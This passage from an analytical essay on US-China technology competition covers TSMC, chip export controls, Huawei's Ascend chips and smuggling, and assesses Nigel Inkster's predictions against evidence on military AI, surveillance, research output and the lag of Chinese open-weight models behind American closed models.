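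According to the programme, TSMC has more than half of the world market and 90 per cent of the most advanced production. Some people in the West fear that this makes Taiwan a more tempting target. Inkster said that some in Taipei instead see the company as a "silicon shield", because its factories might be destroyed in an invasion, either by accident or by the Taiwanese or American government.

Export controls weaken the protection that TSMC's factories give Taiwan. The fewer advanced chips TSMC can sell to China, the less China would lose if an invasion shut the factories down. Meanwhile, the United States has come to rely on them more as demand for AI has grown. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it has so many other reasons for caution that its restraint is weak evidence that TSMC deters it.

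### Huawei from 2019 to the Mate 60 Pro

Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, originally as punishment for selling technology to Iran and obstructing the investigation. The listing had little effect because American companies kept selling Huawei the chips they made outside the United States, and Huawei designed replacements for others and had TSMC make them. In May 2020 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August to any chip for Huawei that involved American technology. Huawei built up an enormous stockpile in the months between.

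The damage to Huawei was still severe. CSIS reports that its revenue fell by 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million. Meanwhile, US officials undercut their own policy by approving licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and nearly $42 billion for SMIC's between November 2020 and April 2021.

In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Chinese state media declared that the sanctions had failed. The chip was an advance that Washington had explicitly tried to prevent, but TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips by 2018, and SMIC still depended on American machines, parts and materials. CSIS's industry sources thought that Chinese toolmakers combined could supply less than a tenth of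 the types of advanced equipment that a factory making such chips needs. Much of the development work also came before the October 2022 rules, so the phone was better evidence that earlier rules had gaps than that the new ones had failed.

### Huawei's position in 2026

Huawei has recovered strongly in its home market. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

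These sales say less about the quality of the chips than they seem to, because Nvidia cannot sell its best products in China. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the two companies directly and estimated the following for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of the chips compared (Ascend 950, B300), in petaflops | 2 | 13.5 |

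Huawei's total comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. In the same 8-bit number format, Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates Huawei's chips higher, placing a version of the Ascend 950 between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The assessments may differ because the newer Huawei chip can use a less precise 4-bit format that the older Nvidia chips do not support. Some work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure Epoch thinks the newest Huawei and Nvidia chips may offer equal value for money. This helps to explain why Chinese companies often run their models on Ascend chips but still largely train them on Nvidia's.

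The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached nearly the same share, 4 per cent, assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. It also assumed 800,000 for 2025 and called its assumptions very aggressive. Epoch now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 that year. So sceptics had underrated Huawei's output, but Nvidia was so far ahead that this hardly changed the comparison.

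SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China. It calculated that Chinese foundries could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for this, and were on course to meet large domestic demand. This is compatible with Epoch's figures, because Epoch thinks the main shortage is of memory. Huawei has admitted that it cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, and it recently raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60 per cent.

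Huawei has responded by connecting very large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2026 it introduced a new computing cluster, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, and announced further chips for 2028 and 2029, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Clusters can partly make up for weaker chips, but they use more electricity and require Huawei to make more chips.

### Smuggling and the controls of late 2026

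On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also told the senators that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. His denial covered Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the inquiry. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

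The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not its scale. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times describes the flow of Nvidia's most sophisticated chips as modest. Smuggling may matter more to Huawei's own production. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips use foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year, and thinks that if Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

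Chinese companies can also rent computing power without moving any chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, and makes it harder for foundries to accept advanced designs from companies that Washington has not approved.

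Washington was tightening the controls again at the end of 2026, a year after relaxing some of them during trade talks. Under the new rule, controls that applied to one Chinese company in 2019 extend to data centres in Brazil.

### Whether the controls delay China or speed it up

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that losing access to TSMC set Huawei back by years. In 2019 TSMC made a Huawei-designed AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world. McGuire has an interest in defending a policy he helped to run, but the history supports his argument. In late 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, so Huawei's engineers clearly knew how to design leading-edge chips. Epoch expects Huawei's AI chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's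 until at least 2030.

Others think the controls defeat their own purpose in the long run. After Washington acted against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, Beijing began to treat self-sufficiency in chips as a matter of national security as well as industrial policy. CSIS puts Beijing's financial support for the effort at more than $100 billion. Beijing already had this ambition, but the controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred foreign suppliers a reason to help domestic ones improve.

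*Hard Then, Harder Now* compares the controls with CoCom, the arrangement through which America and its allies denied technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's restrictions grew over time, which made them harder to enforce and caused quarrels among the allies. The Soviet Union still obtained much of what it wanted. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold it machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it acquired, a weakness that China does not share. One American official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years, which is close to Huawei's present lag.

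Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress in AI no longer depends so heavily on hardware, so controls on chips alone will largely fail to hold China back. This argument is about AI models, and it could be right even if the controls work as intended on chips.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The controls have increased domestic companies' share of the Chinese market, and they have reduced the quality and quantity of the chips that China can get. A customer who turns to Huawei because Nvidia is unavailable adds to China's self-reliance but may be worse off. So far the evidence for delay is stronger, and it supports the "relatively effective" verdict of 2022. Whether the delay lasts will depend largely on Chinese progress in memory and in the machines that print circuits. Epoch does not expect China to have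 its own advanced versions of these machines before 2030.

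## Technological leadership and artificial intelligence

The "supremacy" in Inkster's subtitle can mean at least four things. A country can lead by inventing a technology, producing it in quantity, applying it widely, or setting the standards that others follow. Leading in one does not guarantee leading in another. Americans invented much of mobile telephony, but the United States had no large maker of 5G network equipment when it began restricting Huawei. In artificial intelligence, American companies still lead in invention, while the contest over use and standards is more open.

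### The peer-competitor claim

In his October 2020 blog post, Inkster concluded that China was "on the way to becoming a peer competitor", a rival of roughly equal capability, in all aspects of advanced technology. He wrote that it "could well surpass the USA" unless the Americans took urgent steps to stay ahead.

The condition makes the second claim very hard to refute, so it works better as a warning than as a forecast. If China pulls ahead, Inkster was right, and if it does not, he can say that Washington acted in time. He gave no date and did not say which steps would be enough. The United States' record since then is mixed and does not settle the matter. It has restricted chip exports, and these controls are one of its key tools for protecting its lead in AI, according to the Lowy Institute's *US-China*. But it has also made substantial cuts to research funding, according to *ASPI's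 Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in The Strategist from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

The first claim is easier to check because "all aspects" is a demanding standard. China does not meet it in advanced chips, where Huawei remains years behind Nvidia. Inkster is no less impressed by China, though. In November 2025 he appeared before a parliamentary committee with Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong, who thought China was already past its peak. According to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), Inkster disagreed, saying that China had modernised and was "starting to define what modernisation looks like", and that it was dangerous to write the country off.

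### Inkster's reasons

According to SETA DC's summary of Nigel Inkster's May 2021 talk, China had two advantages: a concentrated state effort to lead in key technologies, and the large volumes of data it generates. It excelled at what the summary calls the "ingenious application" of technology that others had created, but was still weaker than the West in foundational science.

In 2017 China's cabinet made AI a national priority in its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and provinces and cities followed with their own plans (World Economic Forum, 2025). The argument that access to data gave China an advantage was conventional wisdom at the time. WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* called it part of "the usual narrative", in which China would win because it could direct resources centrally and collect data without the limits that liberal democracies impose.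 Alice Han, in Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, recalls that in 2018 most observers thought China was beating the United States in AI, but a few years later most thought it was behind and unlikely to catch up.

Inkster was more cautious about AI itself. In the 2020 post he wrote that "boundless optimism" about it was giving way to greater realism. This was badly timed, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, a few months earlier, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. By June 2026 David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House who is now at MIT, thought one could argue that a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed (Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, 2026). AGI is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.

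The optimists of 2020 were therefore closer to the truth than Inkster. But he had offered AI as an example of how unpredictable technologies are, and his mistake supports that point. It also dates the book, which, according to reviewers, discusses AI mainly in terms of military uses and surveillance.

### Military AI

Ndzendze reports that in chapter nine, on the Chinese armed forces, Inkster emphasised AI, noted that the Pentagon was pursuing it too, and expected this to sustain the rivalry (p. 191). Chapter ten examines how Chinese strategy documents conceive of military AI. Ndzendze reports no judgment by Inkster on how well the systems would work.

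Later evidence is broadly consistent with this account. In October 2025 Sunny Cheung found military procurement documents showing that the Chinese army was adopting DeepSeek's models, according to a summary in the Jamestown Foundation's *Technology Archives*. DeepSeek is a private company and its models are general-purpose, so the army can benefit from commercial progress without developing everything itself. Procurement documents are good evidence of what an army wants but weak evidence of how it would perform in a war.

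A lead of a few months in AI may matter little for weapons, which take years to develop and buy, but it matters more for hacking. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who appeared on the podcast with Edelman, worried that China might be first to get a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and try it out on American defences.

Edelman was more concerned about accidents. If an air-defence system using AI shot down a plane, both governments might be unable to explain what had happened, and they would have less time to talk before responding. This is close to the security dilemmas Inkster feared.

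### Surveillance and social credit

Inkster's reasons fit surveillance best. The state is the main customer, it has the data, and it can apply recognition software without inventing the methods. The city-management technology that worried him is one example. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), an American foundation, describes Chinese "city brains" that combine many streams of data to monitor urban life. It thinks the authorities may use such tools to stop protests before they start.

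Inkster told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the communications systems China supplied to African countries had surveillance capabilities built in. He called this "clearly very unwelcome", but accepted that those countries had gained infrastructure they could not otherwise have had.

The claim in Macwhirter's review about a social credit score for every citizen is much less certain. He attributes the sentence before it, about cameras and fines, to Inkster, but not the claim itself. Ndzendze's review mentions social credit but no universal score. Elsewhere in the book, Inkster described a looser set of administrative and technological tools that the Party was combining to keep order in a consumer society (p. 96). Macwhirter may have been summarising a passage in the book, but the claim should be attributed to him unless someone finds it there.

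This was a common belief at the time. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, described a nationwide system "intended to assess the conduct of every Chinese citizen". Other scholars objected to such accounts. *The Global Age of Algorithm* criticised Western media for warning of an Orwellian dystopia, with The Economist's "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State" among the most hyperbolic headlines. In *Social Credit*, a review of a book by Vincent Brussee, von Blomberg (2023) wrote that the debate "started on uneven factual grounds". Some writers saw a system that punished citizens based on scores, while others saw mainly an attempt to improve financial credit reporting.

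The system can do harm even without a national score. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, studied its development up to 2020 and found that it judged individuals out of context. They see it as part of a "data state" that monitors and evaluates people and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. Researchers disagree about how much data companies and the government exchange, according to NATO StratCom COE, a research centre accredited by the alliance. The amount exchanged matters to Inkster's argument from data, because records kept in separate companies and agencies are less useful to the state than a single pool would be.

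### American and Chinese models in late 2026

The best American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service. Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. The gap between closed and open models is therefore a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries.

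In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had equalled its score. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release, in days |
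|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, lagged by 177 days, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

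Other measurements put the gap between open and closed models at four months or more. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report reached the same figure for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release, which would make the true gap larger.

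Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports a better result for China. When Kimi launched in October, it scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis's separate index of current models, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

On any of these measures, China is close enough to count as a peer competitor in AI models, but it has not surpassed the United States. The results support Inkster's view that China is good at developing what others have started. The Chinese scholar Huang (2025), in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, describes his country's path as "from 1 to 10, not 0 to 1". However, China may follow closely without ever taking the lead. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

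### Data, computing power and algorithms

China's data advantage has held up least well among Inkster's reasons. Records of what people buy and where they go help a company recommend products, and photographs of faces help train recognition software. But a language model learns largely from text and code, much of which developers in both countries can obtain. Observing 1.4 billion people does little to help teach a model to write software. In the McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding, a researcher who follows Chinese AI, had already questioned the comparison between data and oil.

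Data may still give China an advantage in robotics. Chan points out that China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and the strongest supply chain for robot parts. Robots in its factories can collect data for training the next generation, which companies can then use in more factories. He expects China to innovate faster than the United States in this field. If he is right, Inkster's conclusion will hold in robotics, but more because of China's factories than its many consumers.

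Computing power has turned out to be the tighter limit. SETA's list of China's weaknesses omits it, although Inkster discussed chips elsewhere. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines, so Chinese openness is partly a way round the shortage.

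The shortage has also pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on three well-known tests in early 2025 and cost 27 times less to use, though Engelsberg Ideas notes signs that it did worse in private tests. Describing this work as "applying others' inventions" undersells it, since finding a much cheaper way to do something is a kind of invention.

The evidence on whether state effort helps China's AI is mixed. DeepSeek came out of the private sector, and its founder had previously used AI to trade shares. Edelman suspects that the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon exceeds what the Chinese Communist Party can marshal for AI. State planning looks more useful in electricity, which data centres need in enormous quantities. China has more spare grid capacity than the United States and is adding more.

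Chan says the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and care less about building a machine that can do everything. Inkster's emphasis on application has held up well in this respect. But putting AI into factories does not guarantee that the economy will benefit. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will stop China from leading such a revolution.

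Open weights may also help China to set standards. Edelman compares the strategy with 5G, where China combined standards work with cheap manufacturing. He reports that American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their discomfort, because these cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. Developers who build products around a model have some reason to stay with it, but switching models is usually much easier than replacing a phone network. The price advantage is also smaller among the most advanced models. Willison found that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

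### Scientific research and the Australian tracker

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker is the most striking evidence against Inkster's view that China was weak in science. The March 2026 update put China first in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 a year before. According to Information Age, an earlier edition showed China leading in only three of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007.

For each technology in the tracker, ASPI takes the most-cited 10 per cent of research papers and identifies which country produced the most of them from 2021 to 2025. The Strategist says this measures research effort and points to future strength, not present capability. ASPI also finds a "high risk" of Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies, meaning that China publishes more than three times as much of this research as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. A country can meet both conditions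 without controlling the supply of any product.

In the latest update, China overtook the United States in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, yet American companies still had the best language models. Companies often keep their most valuable research secret, so a count of papers leaves it out.

The tracker also covers technologies rather than basic sciences such as physics, so China could lead it and still make fewer fundamental discoveries. But a general weakness in science is hard to reconcile with China's 69 first places. Chan attributes the lead Americans still have in inventing new kinds of AI to their much greater spending on research, computing power and experiments. Edelman gives more credit to the researchers who come to the United States from all over the world, and he warns that the country could squander that advantage.
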